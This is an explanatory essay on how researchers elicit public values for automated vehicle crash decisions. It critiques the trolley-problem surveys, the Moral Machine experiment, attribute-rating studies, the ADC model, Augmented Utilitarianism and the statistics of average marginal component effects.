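# Asking people how automated vehicles should decide: methods of value elicitation and their sensitivity to framing

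## How people are asked what an automated vehicle should do

An automated vehicle drives itself without a human having to intervene. It will sometimes have to choose between paths that put different people at risk, and researchers have spent about a decade asking the public how it should choose. This is called value elicitation, which means asking people questions or observing their choices to learn which values a machine should act on. The questions are mostly short traffic stories. In one, an empty automated vehicle approaches a crosswalk where an adult and a small child are walking. It tries to brake, but a defective wire keeps the brakes from working. It can still steer, so its software has to choose a path.

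Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, presented a version of this story to 204 people recruited on a university campus. They asked what the vehicle should take into account, rather than what participants would do at the wheel, and had participants rate ten considerations, such as bodily harm, legality and arriving on time, from 1 to 5. Ratings like these can end up as numbers in a vehicle's software. They also shift with the wording of the question, the answer options, the viewpoint and the medium, which is a problem if the numbers are meant to represent what people value.

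### Why ask the public at all

A human driver at the crosswalk would have only a second or two and would react by reflex. Rhim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, argue that nobody can hold a driver morally accountable for a reflex, whereas an automated vehicle swerves because of software that somebody wrote beforehand. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, had already argued that automated vehicles will crash occasionally even when every sensor and algorithm works perfectly. Unlike a train, a road vehicle can predict several ways of crashing and choose the least damaging. Some of those choices have a moral component, and Goodall saw no obvious way to write human morals into code.

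Somebody has to decide what counts as damage and how much it counts. Rhim and colleagues point out that engineers, transport experts and policymakers currently do this, and that they may not share the values of future users. There are also too few past crashes to learn acceptable behaviour from. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, add that laws and ethical codes lag behind the technology, and that people will not accept vehicles they do not trust. Whom to ask depends on the aim. Buyers matter most if the aim is acceptance, but if it is a fair rule for everyone at risk, pedestrians have at least as good a claim to be heard.

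Some philosophers doubt that people's answers can establish what a vehicle should do. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that engineers who use such answers as a benchmark treat survey data as a proxy for moral facts. *What should AI see?* (2022) describes a dilemma in which building in each person's or region's intuitions may lead to moral relativism, while building in the majority's may lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. It also reports a proposal by the philosopher Jason Millar, who imagines a child running out in front of a tunnel, so that either the child or the vehicle's passenger must die. Millar thinks that the people involved should have a part in that decision, and that it does not belong to the engineer or the manufacturer.

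A more modest use of surveys avoids much of this. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, let the legislator decide which considerations a vehicle may act on. The survey then only has to show what people think, which is still difficult.

Another common reply from automotive engineers is that a vehicle that drives slowly, keeps its distance and obeys the law will never face the dilemma. That is probably right for most dilemmas, and a second brake circuit would do more to protect the child on the crosswalk than any questionnaire. But vehicles still face trade-offs when the stakes are lower. In another scenario from the campus study, a vehicle is on a narrow one-way road with a pedestrian on each sidewalk, one of them in a wheelchair. Nobody is about to die, but moving away from one pedestrian brings the vehicle closer to the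 other, and it has to choose how much room to give each of them whether or not anyone has been surveyed.

### From the trolley problem to the questionnaire

The crosswalk story derives from the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. She compared the driver with a judge who could stop a deadly riot by having an innocent man executed. Both cases involve trading one life for five, yet steering seems acceptable and the execution does not. Foot wanted to find the principle that explains the difference. Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976, and philosophers later invented dozens of variants.

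The trolley problem was a survey question before it was a philosophical one. Frank Chapman Sharp included a version in a 1905 moral questionnaire for Wisconsin undergraduates, in which the switchman's own child was on the track. Psychologists began studying the problem seriously in 2001. In their surveys, about 90% of respondents would divert the trolley, sacrificing one person to save five, but a majority disapproves of pushing a man off a footbridge to achieve the same result. Foot and Thomson were interested in this sensitivity to detail itself, but it is a measurement problem for someone who wants a number to put into a vehicle.

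Surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues introduced automated vehicles into research on trolley dilemmas. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), they asked which way of programming a vehicle would be most moral when harm is unavoidable, and participants preferred one that sacrifices its passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians. The Moral Machine, an online game built on the same kind of dilemma, then collected some forty million decisions. According to *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the trolley dilemma had by then "left the moral philosophy classroom and entered into national policy conversations". Edmond Awad, one of the game's creators, said its original aim was purely descriptive, but *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* cites a later proposal to automate decisions by aggregating the answers.

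Rhim and colleagues list several criticisms of surveys of this type. The stories offer only two outcomes and leave out regulations and responsibility. The surveys tend to start from one moral theory, usually one that counts lives, and so favour it when interpreting the answers. They also ask people to choose victims by sex or age, which many consider unjust in itself. Some studies use other methods. *Morality on the road* (2025) uses low-stakes traffic stories, and Reed Mobility's *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023) combined a survey with workshops. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked interviewees which moral aspects a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, without giving them a specific scenario or a list of answers. An open question like this can bring up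 aspects the researcher hadn't thought of, but it doesn't measure how much people value one aspect relative to another.

### The steps from an attribute to a path

To turn people's opinions into a steering decision, researchers choose attributes, build scenarios, ask people what the vehicle should do, estimate weights, combine the answers and use the result in the vehicle. Most studies cover only some of these steps, but Gros's dissertation, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026), covers them all.

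An attribute is a feature of a situation that may count morally, such as physical harm or legality, and its levels are the values it can take. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) gives physical harm four levels, from no harm to a fatality. It does not include age as an attribute, because age can matter for different reasons. People may want to protect a child on a crosswalk because small children are worse at getting out of the way, which falls under "perceived vulnerability", or because the child has lived for so little time, which falls under "fair innings". This step produces a list of attributes with definitions and, where the study needs them, levels.

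The scenario turns selected levels into a situation that a participant can judge. In the crosswalk story, the two pedestrians differ only in age, so a researcher may be able to attribute an answer to that difference. This story is a critical scenario, meaning that serious harm is likely, while the wheelchair story is non-critical.

The form of the question then determines what kind of data the next step receives. In the campus studies, participants scored the relevance of each attribute from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The alternative is a forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the outcomes offered. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, reproduces a Moral Machine item in which a vehicle with failed brakes either stays on course and kills a woman, a boy and a girl on the crossing, or swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers,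 a woman and two elderly people. Relevance scores show whether an attribute matters to people but not what they would give up for it, since participants can give every attribute a 5. A forced choice requires them to give up one outcome for another.

A researcher can estimate weights from many choices. A weight is a number for how much an attribute adds to or subtracts from the value of an option, and the researcher looks for the set of weights that would have made the observed choices most probable. Gros and colleagues estimated weights and combined participants' preferences in one step, by pooling the choices of 87 participants and estimating one set of weights for critical scenarios and another for non-critical ones. Pooling is convenient, but it can hide disagreement. If half the participants would protect the child almost whatever the consequences and the other half think age should never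 count, the pooled weight for age would be moderate and match neither group's view.

The weights finally go into an ethical goal function, a formula that scores the vehicle's options. In the simplest form that Gros and colleagues give, it is a weighted sum:

U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is the state of the world that a path leads to, Aᵢ(x) is the level of attribute i in that state, uᵢ turns the level into a value, and wᵢ is the weight. The vehicle predicts where each path leads, computes U and takes the path with the highest score. Suppose that at the crosswalk either path kills the person on it. Physical harm is then the same for both paths and cancels out, so the decision depends on what the child's age contributes through the other attributes. If the legislator removes those attributes, the paths score the same and the formula can't rank them.

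Each step uses only the results of the one before, so an early omission is hard to repair. For the choice experiment, Gros and colleagues kept five attributes that they say were consistently ranked most relevant in earlier work, and added environmental harm because earlier participants had suggested it. The five do not include perceived vulnerability, although it came third in critical scenarios in the relevance study, with a mean of 3.55, ahead of fair innings (3.08) and legality (2.42). The model has no attribute for vulnerability, so if people protect a child because the child cannot jump aside, some of that concern may appear as a weight on years of life.

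### Preferences people state and preferences they act on

People express stated preferences about situations they only imagine, while observers infer revealed preferences from what people do when the consequences are real. A forced choice between two imaginary crashes is still a stated preference, even though it looks like behaviour and Gros and colleagues speak of "actual choices". They acknowledge that such a choice may not match real decisions. Nearly everything known about the crosswalk case comes from stated preferences, because nobody can stage it for real.

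In the one attempt to stage the trolley problem, a group led by the YouTuber Michael Stevens in 2017 put seven people, one at a time, in what each believed was a real switching station, with a train heading for five workers. Five of the seven did not pull the lever, although about 90% of survey respondents say one should. Seven people are far too few to estimate a rate, and people who freeze in a crisis may still think they should act. Still, the result raises the concern that people are less likely to pull the lever than their survey answers suggest.

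*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) recounts that Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of vehicles that sacrifice their passengers but preferred not to travel in one, and warns against drawing early conclusions from public surveys. Both answers are stated preferences, one about what is right and the other about what respondents would use themselves. The difference between them is often mistaken for a gap between what people say and what they do.

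### Rewording a question and asking a different one

In the strict sense, a framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is presented when the facts stay the same. For example, participants may answer differently when told that a path "spares the child" than when told that the same path "runs over the adult". The standard example is the Asian disease experiment, which described the same health programmes by either the lives they save or the deaths they allow. An order effect is a change in the answer to one question caused by earlier questions. Someone who has just judged a jaywalker may give more weight to legality at the crosswalk. Gros and colleagues showed their choice tasks in random order, which spreads such influences across the sample but does not stop them from affecting each participant.

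Changing the answer options can change people's answers without changing their views, even when the scenario stays the same. A participant who wants the vehicle to choose at random, but is offered only "adult" and "child", will pick one of them. Gros and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why social status came last in their relevance scores but fifth in the Moral Machine, where people chose between two outcomes and may have settled for the "least worse". This is a guess, and they also mention that their participants were European students.

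Researchers can also add information or give the participant another role. Participants are judging a new situation if they are told that the child ran out against a red light, or that their own family is in the vehicle. Some changes of medium also change the situation, because an animation shows speeds and distances that participants would have to imagine from a line drawing.

Researchers often use the word "framing" for all of this, which makes it too easy to call a result a bias. A bias is an error, so anyone who claims to have found one must show that at least one of the answers is mistaken. This is fairly simple when only the wording changes, because participants have no new reason to answer differently. But the person who wanted a random choice has made no error, and someone who protects pedestrians as an onlooker but their own family as a passenger has not necessarily made one either.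 Many people think such partiality towards one's family is permissible.

Wording, answer options and roles need different remedies. Researchers can test several wordings and distrust any weight that does not hold across them. The answer options should probably match what the vehicle can do. The choice of role is open to argument and has no technical fix, such as a larger sample, because someone has to decide whose standpoint counts. Gros and colleagues chose the detached observer and appealed to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that fair rules are those people would accept without knowing their own place in the situation.

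It is not always easy to tell whether a change in wording also changes the question. For example, a researcher who replaces "stay" and "swerve" with "left" and "right" also stops telling participants whom the vehicle would hit if it did nothing. Many people, including some moral philosophers, think it is worse to kill than to let die, so if the answers change, the missing information may be the reason.

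## Choosing the attributes people are asked about

Researchers can only estimate weights for the attributes they include in a survey. Leaving an attribute out of a weighted sum has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, though the formula looks just as precise. If no researcher asks whether it matters that a pedestrian crossed against a red light, the vehicle will treat that pedestrian the same as one who crossed legally, even though nobody decided that it should.

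Gros and colleagues criticize earlier studies for choosing their attributes without a clear reason. The Moral Machine varied the number of people killed and their sex, age and social status, and players could not name anything else that mattered to them. Gros and colleagues instead drew a starting list from moral psychology and medical ethics, asked people to score its items in traffic scenarios, and let them add any they thought were missing.

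### Where the starting list comes from

The psychological part is Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality. According to this theory, people find an act more immoral the more they see an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient (whoever suffers the damage). At the crosswalk, the agent is the vehicle, or perhaps its programmer, and the patient is the child or the adult. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, explain that perceived immorality depends on a broken norm, negative feeling and, above all, perceived harm. They cite a study in which the time people took to call an act immoral predicted the time they took to call it harmful.

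Perceptions of harm change. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* gives the example of smoking, which people long regarded as a personal choice but began to condemn once it was clear that secondhand smoke harms children. If people moralize what they perceive as harmful, any list of moral attributes can go out of date.

*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects that the theory's proponents define moral situations by necessary and sufficient conditions, whereas decades of research show that the way people categorise things shifts with context. Aliman and Kester use a looser version, in which the agent-damage-patient template is fuzzy and condemnation is a matter of degree. The dispute probably matters little for the list of attributes, because Gros and colleagues use the theory mainly to get three headings: patient, action and agent. For example, legality is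 on the list under "action", even though running a red light on an empty road harms no patient.

Gros and colleagues use medical ethics to choose the attributes. They compare a vehicle that must endanger either a child or an adult to a doctor who has medicine for only one of them. The harm to a pedestrian corresponds to a patient's need for treatment, and repairs and delay correspond to the cost of treatment. A pedestrian who steps out without looking is like a patient whose smoking caused their illness and who, on some views, has a weaker claim to care.

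The resulting classification has five levels:

1. the patient, the action or the agent
2. utility, fairness or cost
3. subdivisions of these, such as harm and social utility
4. the ten attributes that participants score
5. concrete features that a scenario can show, such as age, profession or disability

One route to the child on the crosswalk runs from patient through utility, harm and perceived vulnerability to age.

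In an earlier paper, Gros and three co-authors tied the ten attributes to principlism, an approach to medical ethics built on the four principles of respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. But none of the attributes represents autonomy. Many people might think it matters that a passenger chose to get into the vehicle while a pedestrian did not choose to be near it, but the questionnaire had no item for whether someone had accepted the risk.

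### How 100 participants scored the list

Gros and colleagues recruited 100 people on campus and paid them €10 each. The participants read scenarios in pairs, one critical and one non-critical, with each pair built around a single feature such as a child, a disability or a profession. In the critical scenario about profession, a cashier and a lawyer who look alike are on the crosswalk when an empty vehicle's brakes fail. There were eleven features, and participants scored all ten attributes in every scenario, explained their answers and could add attributes of their own. The average scores were:

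| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility of the pedestrian | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Lottery (choosing at random) | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Preservation of the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
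| Social utility (social status) | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Preservation of the car ranks eighth in critical scenarios but second in non-critical ones, just behind physical harm. Gros and colleagues count four differences between the two kinds of scenario as significant: physical harm, psychological harm, legality and preservation of the car. The differences for fair innings and arrival time had p-values of about 0.03, which is weak evidence for ten comparisons.

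They infer that the weights in a vehicle's formula may have to change with the situation. This doesn't yet follow, because a relevance score reflects both how much people care about something and how much of it is at stake. When nobody is likely to get hurt, the paths hardly differ in physical harm, but a scratched door is still a real possibility. Participants with one fixed set of weights could therefore give much the same scores.

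Some of the averages also hide disagreement. In critical scenarios, the standard deviation was 1.61 for the lottery and 1.53 for fair innings. It would have been 1.41 if participants had used all five scores equally often, so many answers must lie near the ends of the scale. The lottery's average of 2.39 therefore probably combines people who reject a random choice with others who want one, rather than reflecting mild indifference. Participants agreed much more about physical harm, which had a standard deviation of 0.77.

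Low scores are ambiguous too. Gros and colleagues report that participants overwhelmingly thought a vehicle should not use social status, which is a stronger claim than that status makes no difference. A weight of zero would satisfy someone who thinks status makes no difference, but someone who wants it banned might still object if it affected decisions indirectly, for example if counting psychological harm gave a married lawyer more protection than a single cashier.

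Of the 100 participants, 73 were between 18 and 24 and the rest were between 25 and 34, so no senior judged the scenario about a senior. Gros and colleagues call the sample potentially biased and say that they were testing the method, not deciding which attributes to keep. One of their tests was whether the attributes received different scores. The scores did differ, but any list that includes both serious injury and late arrival would probably pass that test.

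### What keeping the highest average does

Gros and colleagues averaged each attribute's scores within each scenario, and the table shows the highest of these averages among the scenarios relevant to that attribute. Moral responsibility had only one relevant scenario of each type, whereas social utility had several, including those about profession, gender and family status. Using the highest average suits the study's aim of finding out whether an attribute is ever relevant.

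An attribute's highest average across scenarios is a poor guide to how much the attribute usually matters. This is partly due to chance, since an attribute with three relevant scenarios has three opportunities to get a high average by luck. The effect is small here. With about 96 answers per average and a standard deviation of 1.3, the highest average among three equally relevant scenarios would be about a tenth of a point too high.

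Picking the most favourable scenario matters more. Participants' explanations suggest that the high score for psychological harm comes mostly from family status. One participant wrote that a man's death would probably hurt more people if he had a family. The score of 3.69 therefore seems to describe a case in which participants knew about the family. A vehicle approaching a crosswalk would rarely have this information, so using 3.69 as a general measure would overstate what psychological harm contributes there.

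The rule could also distort the comparison between the two columns, because an attribute's highest critical and non-critical averages may come from different features. Legality and preservation of the car do not have this problem, because each had only one pair of scenarios. The rule makes social utility's last place more convincing, since it ranked last even though its score was the highest of several averages.

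### What "age" stands for

People who want the vehicle at the crosswalk to spare the child may be thinking of the family's grief, as well as fair innings and perceived vulnerability. That grief falls under psychological harm in the classification. Age also appears under social status, because some people argue for protecting young adults who still have a working life ahead of them.

All of these reasons can favour the child, so the original scenario can't separate them. If the child is replaced with an 80-year-old who uses a walking frame, fair innings favours the younger adult, perceived vulnerability favours the 80-year-old, and the family's grief could favour either. A vehicle that had learned only to favour younger people would steer towards the 80-year-old, even if respondents had wanted to protect whoever cannot jump aside.

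Gros and colleagues address this by having participants score the reasons rather than age itself. They conclude that fair innings is one reason people protect children and can be a separate attribute. This improves on asking about age, but it relies on people knowing their own reasons. Someone who simply wants the child to live may give a high score to every attribute that supports this, and a formula that adds the scores would count one concern three times. Scenarios that separate the reasons, like the one with the walking frame, would be a better test.

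### What participants added

At the end, Gros and colleagues asked participants whether the attributes completely described the vehicle's decision, and the answers split 51 to 49. When asked what was missing, participants most often mentioned the surroundings, such as whether the vehicle is in a city or on an empty country road, and the consequences of a crash there. Gros and colleagues turned this into "environmental harm", which covers damage to property, nature and animals. They also added energy efficiency, which participants had suggested too. Neither addition has a score in the table.

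The rewording may have lost some of what participants meant. A participant who mentions a city centre may be worried about bystanders, but Gros and colleagues' definition of environmental harm does not include them. The researchers could easily have checked by showing participants the new definition.

In the earlier paper, Gros and the co-authors said they believed that a large and representative enough sample can produce an exhaustive list of attributes. A sample of a hundred students and staff can't refute that, but there is reason to doubt it, because people add what a scenario brings to mind. A crosswalk story with an empty vehicle, for example, is unlikely to make anyone think of a frightened passenger. More participants reading the same stories would mostly repeat the same suggestions, so different stories would probably help more.

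### Judging the driver, the deed and the outcome

According to the Agent-Deed-Consequences (ADC) model, people judge conduct in traffic by three broad components: the driver's character and intentions (the agent), whether the driver follows the rules (the deed) and what happens (the consequences). Researchers vary these components in short stories and see how the judgments change, so participants don't have to report their own reasons.

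For *Morality on the road*, Michael Pflanzer and colleagues surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is running late while driving a child to school. The parent either stops or speeds up at a yellow light, and the child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. This gives eight versions. Each participant read one of them and one version of a second story about taking a cat to the vet, and rated the moral acceptability of the driver's conduct in each from 1 to 10.

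The deed accounted for about 10% of the variation in the ratings, the agent for 5% and the consequences for 4%. Good drivers who followed the rules received an average rating of 7.8, and bad drivers who broke them received 2.9. Good drivers who broke the rules and bad drivers who followed them both averaged about 4.6 or 4.7, so good character raised ratings roughly as much as good conduct.

But the components explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings of the cat story, which was not statistically significant, and the researchers dropped the story after seeing this. In the school story alone, their model explained about half the variation, and character mattered slightly more than the deed. The evidence for the model in traffic therefore comes largely from one story about a yellow light.

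The researchers also expected utilitarians to care more about consequences, deontologists (who judge acts by duties and rules) more about the deed, and virtue ethicists more about character. They found no such differences. In NC State's press release about the study, *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, co-author Veljko Dubljević concluded that "we can generalize the findings". The researchers are more careful in the article, where they note that the respondents were mostly North American and that the stories were about human drivers.

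The grouping has a further problem. A clustering algorithm sorted the philosophers by how far they agreed with statements typical of each theory, which produced 159 virtue ethicists, 78 utilitarians and 37 deontologists. On average, the "virtue ethicists" agreed with the deontological statements more than the deontologists did (5.47 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale) and with the utilitarian statements more than the utilitarians did (5.93 against 5.53). Most of the "virtue ethicists" may have agreed with everything, so finding no difference between these groups is weak evidence that the schools agree about traffic.

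Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, tested the model again on 457 professional ethicists and a separate group of laypeople, using new stories, some of them presented as video clips. The driver's character had a strong and consistent influence. The effects of rule-following and collisions were less robust, and the results varied between text and video. The ethicists again tended to agree with one another whatever theory they preferred.

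The most dependable component is thus the hardest to apply to an automated vehicle, which has no character in the ordinary sense. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that its goals and driving style, such as how it accelerates and brakes, can play a similar role. The "agent" heading in Gros and colleagues' list instead covers arrival time and the cost of repairs, so their participants had no item for whether the vehicle drives aggressively. Gros and colleagues object that the ADC model often isn't detailed enough to specify attributes. For example, it includes consequences but doesn't establish how a bruise compares with a broken leg.

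### Whether Augmented Utilitarianism is non-normative

Gros and colleagues built their list within Augmented Utilitarianism, a framework that Aliman and Kester proposed for advanced AI in general in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019). Kester also co-authored the attribute study. Aliman and Kester wanted to prevent a machine from achieving a goal literally in a way that nobody wants, such as paralysing people's faces into a permanent smile when told to make them smile.

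They blame this partly on scoring outcomes alone. Classical utilitarianism assigns a value U(s′) to the resulting state s′. Augmented Utilitarianism values the whole transition as a particular person sees it:

Uₚ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the starting situation, a is the action, and p is the person judging, whom Aliman and Kester call the experiencer. Suppose the adult dies in two versions of the crosswalk story. In one he steps into the vehicle's lane, and in the other the vehicle swerves onto the sidewalk where he is standing. If the end states are otherwise the same, U(s′) must be equal for both, but Uₚ can be lower for the swerve if the person judging considers it worse. The framework combines the concerns of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, and adds the viewpoint of the people who judge.

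Aliman and Kester call the framework non-normative because it does not specify what anyone ought to do. It is meant to show what a society should want a machine to do if that society chooses its own goals and wants to maximise expected utility. The label is partly right, since the framework fixes no weights, participants can give fair innings a 1, and the legislator can remove it. Gros and colleagues included controversial attributes such as social status so that people could reject them.

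The claim is harder to defend for the starting list. In the dissertation, Gros calls the framework "meta-ethical" and the set of attributes "principlist", but principlism is a view about what doctors should take into account, so a list derived from it already contains moral judgments. Aliman and Kester argue in *Requisite Variety* that people need not agree on weights, only on a set of acceptable parameters, a way of combining preferences and a measure of success, but much of the moral disagreement is about these three things. For example, someone who thinks a vehicle must never consider personal traits rejects part of the set, and someone who thinks lives cannot be traded against repair bills rejects the weighted sum.

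Aliman and Kester also want to correct biases in people's judgments, for instance by letting people experience future situations in virtual reality, but someone has to decide which judgments are biased.

Letting participants add attributes only partly offsets the researchers' influence in choosing the first ten. Those ten appeared with a rating scale in every scenario, while participants had to think of new ones unprompted. Of the six attributes in the later choice experiment, five came from the researchers' list and one from participants. This may only mean that the original list was good. To test this, a second team could draw up its own list from open interviews like those of Suryana and colleagues, without seeing the original, and repeat the study with it.

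## Forced choices between crash outcomes in the Moral Machine

Players of the Moral Machine had to choose who died in each dilemma. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million of these choices to find out how strongly nine factors affect whom people want an automated vehicle to spare. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made the choices between June 2016 and December 2017. Researchers have also built a voting system from the game's data and put its dilemmas to language models, so quirks in the game's design can affect that work too.

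### How the game put a session together

Each session had 13 dilemmas. In each one, an automated vehicle's brakes had failed, and it could either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The software chose one to five members for each group from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an athlete, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Six of the nine factors are the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Each session had two dilemmas about each of these factors, plus one with completely random characters. The other three factors, which varied alongside the first six, are whether the vehicle stays on course or swerves, whether a group is in the vehicle or on the crosswalk, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

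To build a dilemma about age, the software first drew a number from one to five, then drew that many pairs of characters who differed only in age, such as a boy and a man, or a woman and an elderly woman. The younger member of each pair went into one group and the older into the other. The software then drew which group would die if the vehicle stayed on course, whether one of the groups was in the vehicle, and whether there were traffic lights and who was crossing against them. Awad and colleagues calculate that this procedure can produce about 26 million different dilemmas, so a player was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

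Players saw a drawing of each outcome, with skulls marking the characters who would die, and the question "What should the self-driving car do?" They could click a button to read a written description. They then clicked on one outcome and moved to the next dilemma. They could not answer that the vehicle should treat both groups equally, and other researchers later objected to this omission. After the thirteenth dilemma, the game showed players which characters they had spared and sacrificed most, and how their choices compared with those of other players.

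The names of the factors are broader than the comparisons behind them. "Young against old" combines children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly, so its result does not isolate the choice in the crosswalk story between a child and an adult. In the dilemmas about number, the larger group contained a copy of the smaller one plus extra characters, which could include cats. For social status, Awad and colleagues limited the analysis to executives and homeless people. That contrast is much starker than the one between the lawyer and the cashier in the campus study, which may be another reason status ranked higher in the Moral Machine.

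### From choices to an average effect

Each dilemma varies several attributes at once, so a single choice can't show which of them mattered to the player. If a player spares a girl who is crossing on green and sacrifices an elderly man who is crossing on red, the reason could be age, sex or the traffic light. Conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes, addresses this problem by varying the attributes at random. Over many choices, girls cross on red about as often as elderly men do, so the effect of the light averages out when the two groups are compared.

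The usual result of such an analysis is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes level. The researcher holds the other attributes fixed while making the comparison, then averages over all their combinations:

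AMCE(ℓ, ℓ₀) = Σₐ π(a) · [P(ℓ, a) − P(ℓ₀, a)]

Here ℓ is the new level of the attribute, ℓ₀ is the level it replaces, and a is a combination of levels of all the other attributes. P(ℓ, a) is the probability that people choose (in the Moral Machine, spare) an option with level ℓ and combination a, and π(a) is the share of options that have combination a.

In an invented example, people decide 200 times whether a vehicle should spare a child or an adult. Both pedestrians are crossing on green in half of the dilemmas and on red in the other half.

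| Light | Spared the child | Spared the adult | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Red | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.20 |

The AMCE of being a child is ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.40. If the researcher had shown a green light in three quarters of the dilemmas, the same people would have produced an AMCE of ¾ × 0.60 + ¼ × 0.20 = 0.50 without changing their opinions. Awad and colleagues faced this problem because their software showed crossings without traffic lights more often than crossings with them. They corrected for it by giving the rarer cases more weight.

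The method also assumes that people would judge a dilemma the same way wherever it came in the session and whichever outcome was on the left. Awad and colleagues compared the effects across all 13 positions and both sides of the screen, and found only small differences.

The strongest of the nine preferences was for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more characters over fewer and the young over the old. Players also favoured pedestrians crossing legally, executives, the fit and women, in descending order of strength. They had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and a weaker one for staying on course.

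The effect of age was 0.49, and that of staying on course was 0.06. Every dilemma about age had a younger and an older group, and players had to spare exactly one, so an effect of 0.49 means they spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. An effect of 0.06 means they chose to stay on course about 53% of the time and to swerve about 47%.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, point out that this analysis doesn't assume any particular form for people's utility functions. This helps describe what people chose, but it also means that an AMCE is not a weight. We can't put 0.49 into an ethical goal function, or conclude that age matters eight times as much to people as staying on course.

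### Why an average effect is not a vote

According to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), the AMCE averages over both the direction and the intensity of people's preferences, so it can be positive even when most people prefer the alternative.

Suppose 100 people judge dilemmas between a child and an adult. Forty always spare the child. The other sixty prefer to spare the adult, but they care more about who is crossing legally. If only one of the two is crossing legally, they spare that one. They spare the adult in the remaining half of the dilemmas, where both are crossing legally or both illegally.

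For each of the forty, the effect of being a child is +1. For each of the sixty, it is −1 in the half of the dilemmas where age decides and 0 in the other half, where the child is as likely as the adult to be the one crossing legally. This averages out at −0.5. The AMCE is the mean of these individual effects, as *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) explains:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = +0.10

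The survey would show a preference for the child, although the adult would win a vote by 60 to 40. If the researcher removed the traffic light from the study, respondents would decide every dilemma by age and the AMCE would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.20, even though their preferences had not changed.

This affects some factors in the Moral Machine more than others. No individual effect can be greater than 1, so an average of 0.49 means that at least 49% of players, weighted by how much they played, favoured the young. In practice a majority very probably did. For staying on course, the same reasoning shows only that at least 6% favoured it. That result could come from a small group that never wants the vehicle to swerve and a large group that hardly cares or even slightly prefers swerving.

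The estimated effects also depend on how the groups are paired. In the data behind the main results, players always judged women against men and young against old, never two groups of the same kind. Awad and colleagues estimate that if same-kind dilemmas had made up half of the data, the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status would have halved, while those of legality, staying on course and being a pedestrian would have grown. For age, when both groups are young or both are old, players spare exactly half of the groups. Adding such dilemmas therefore pulls the rates at which players spare the young (75%) and the old (25%) towards 50%, and the effect drops from 0.49 to about 0.25.

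In the completely random dilemmas, a lone cat's probability of survival was only 0.16 lower than a lone adult's, even though species had the largest effect of all. This is probably because the lone character often faced a larger group, which players spared whether the lone character was a cat or an adult.

### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players. They then rescaled each effect to show how far a country lies above or below the average country, and had an algorithm group countries with similar profiles. Three clusters came out:

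- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern one, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some territories with French ties

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters were about equally inclined to spare people who cross legally.

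Because of the rescaling, these scores show only how countries compare with one another. Players in an Eastern country that scores low on sparing the young may still spare the child far more often than the grandfather. Estimates from the smallest samples are also imprecise. If 101 players each finish one session, they judge about 200 dilemmas about age in total, which gives that country's effect a margin of error of roughly ±0.12.

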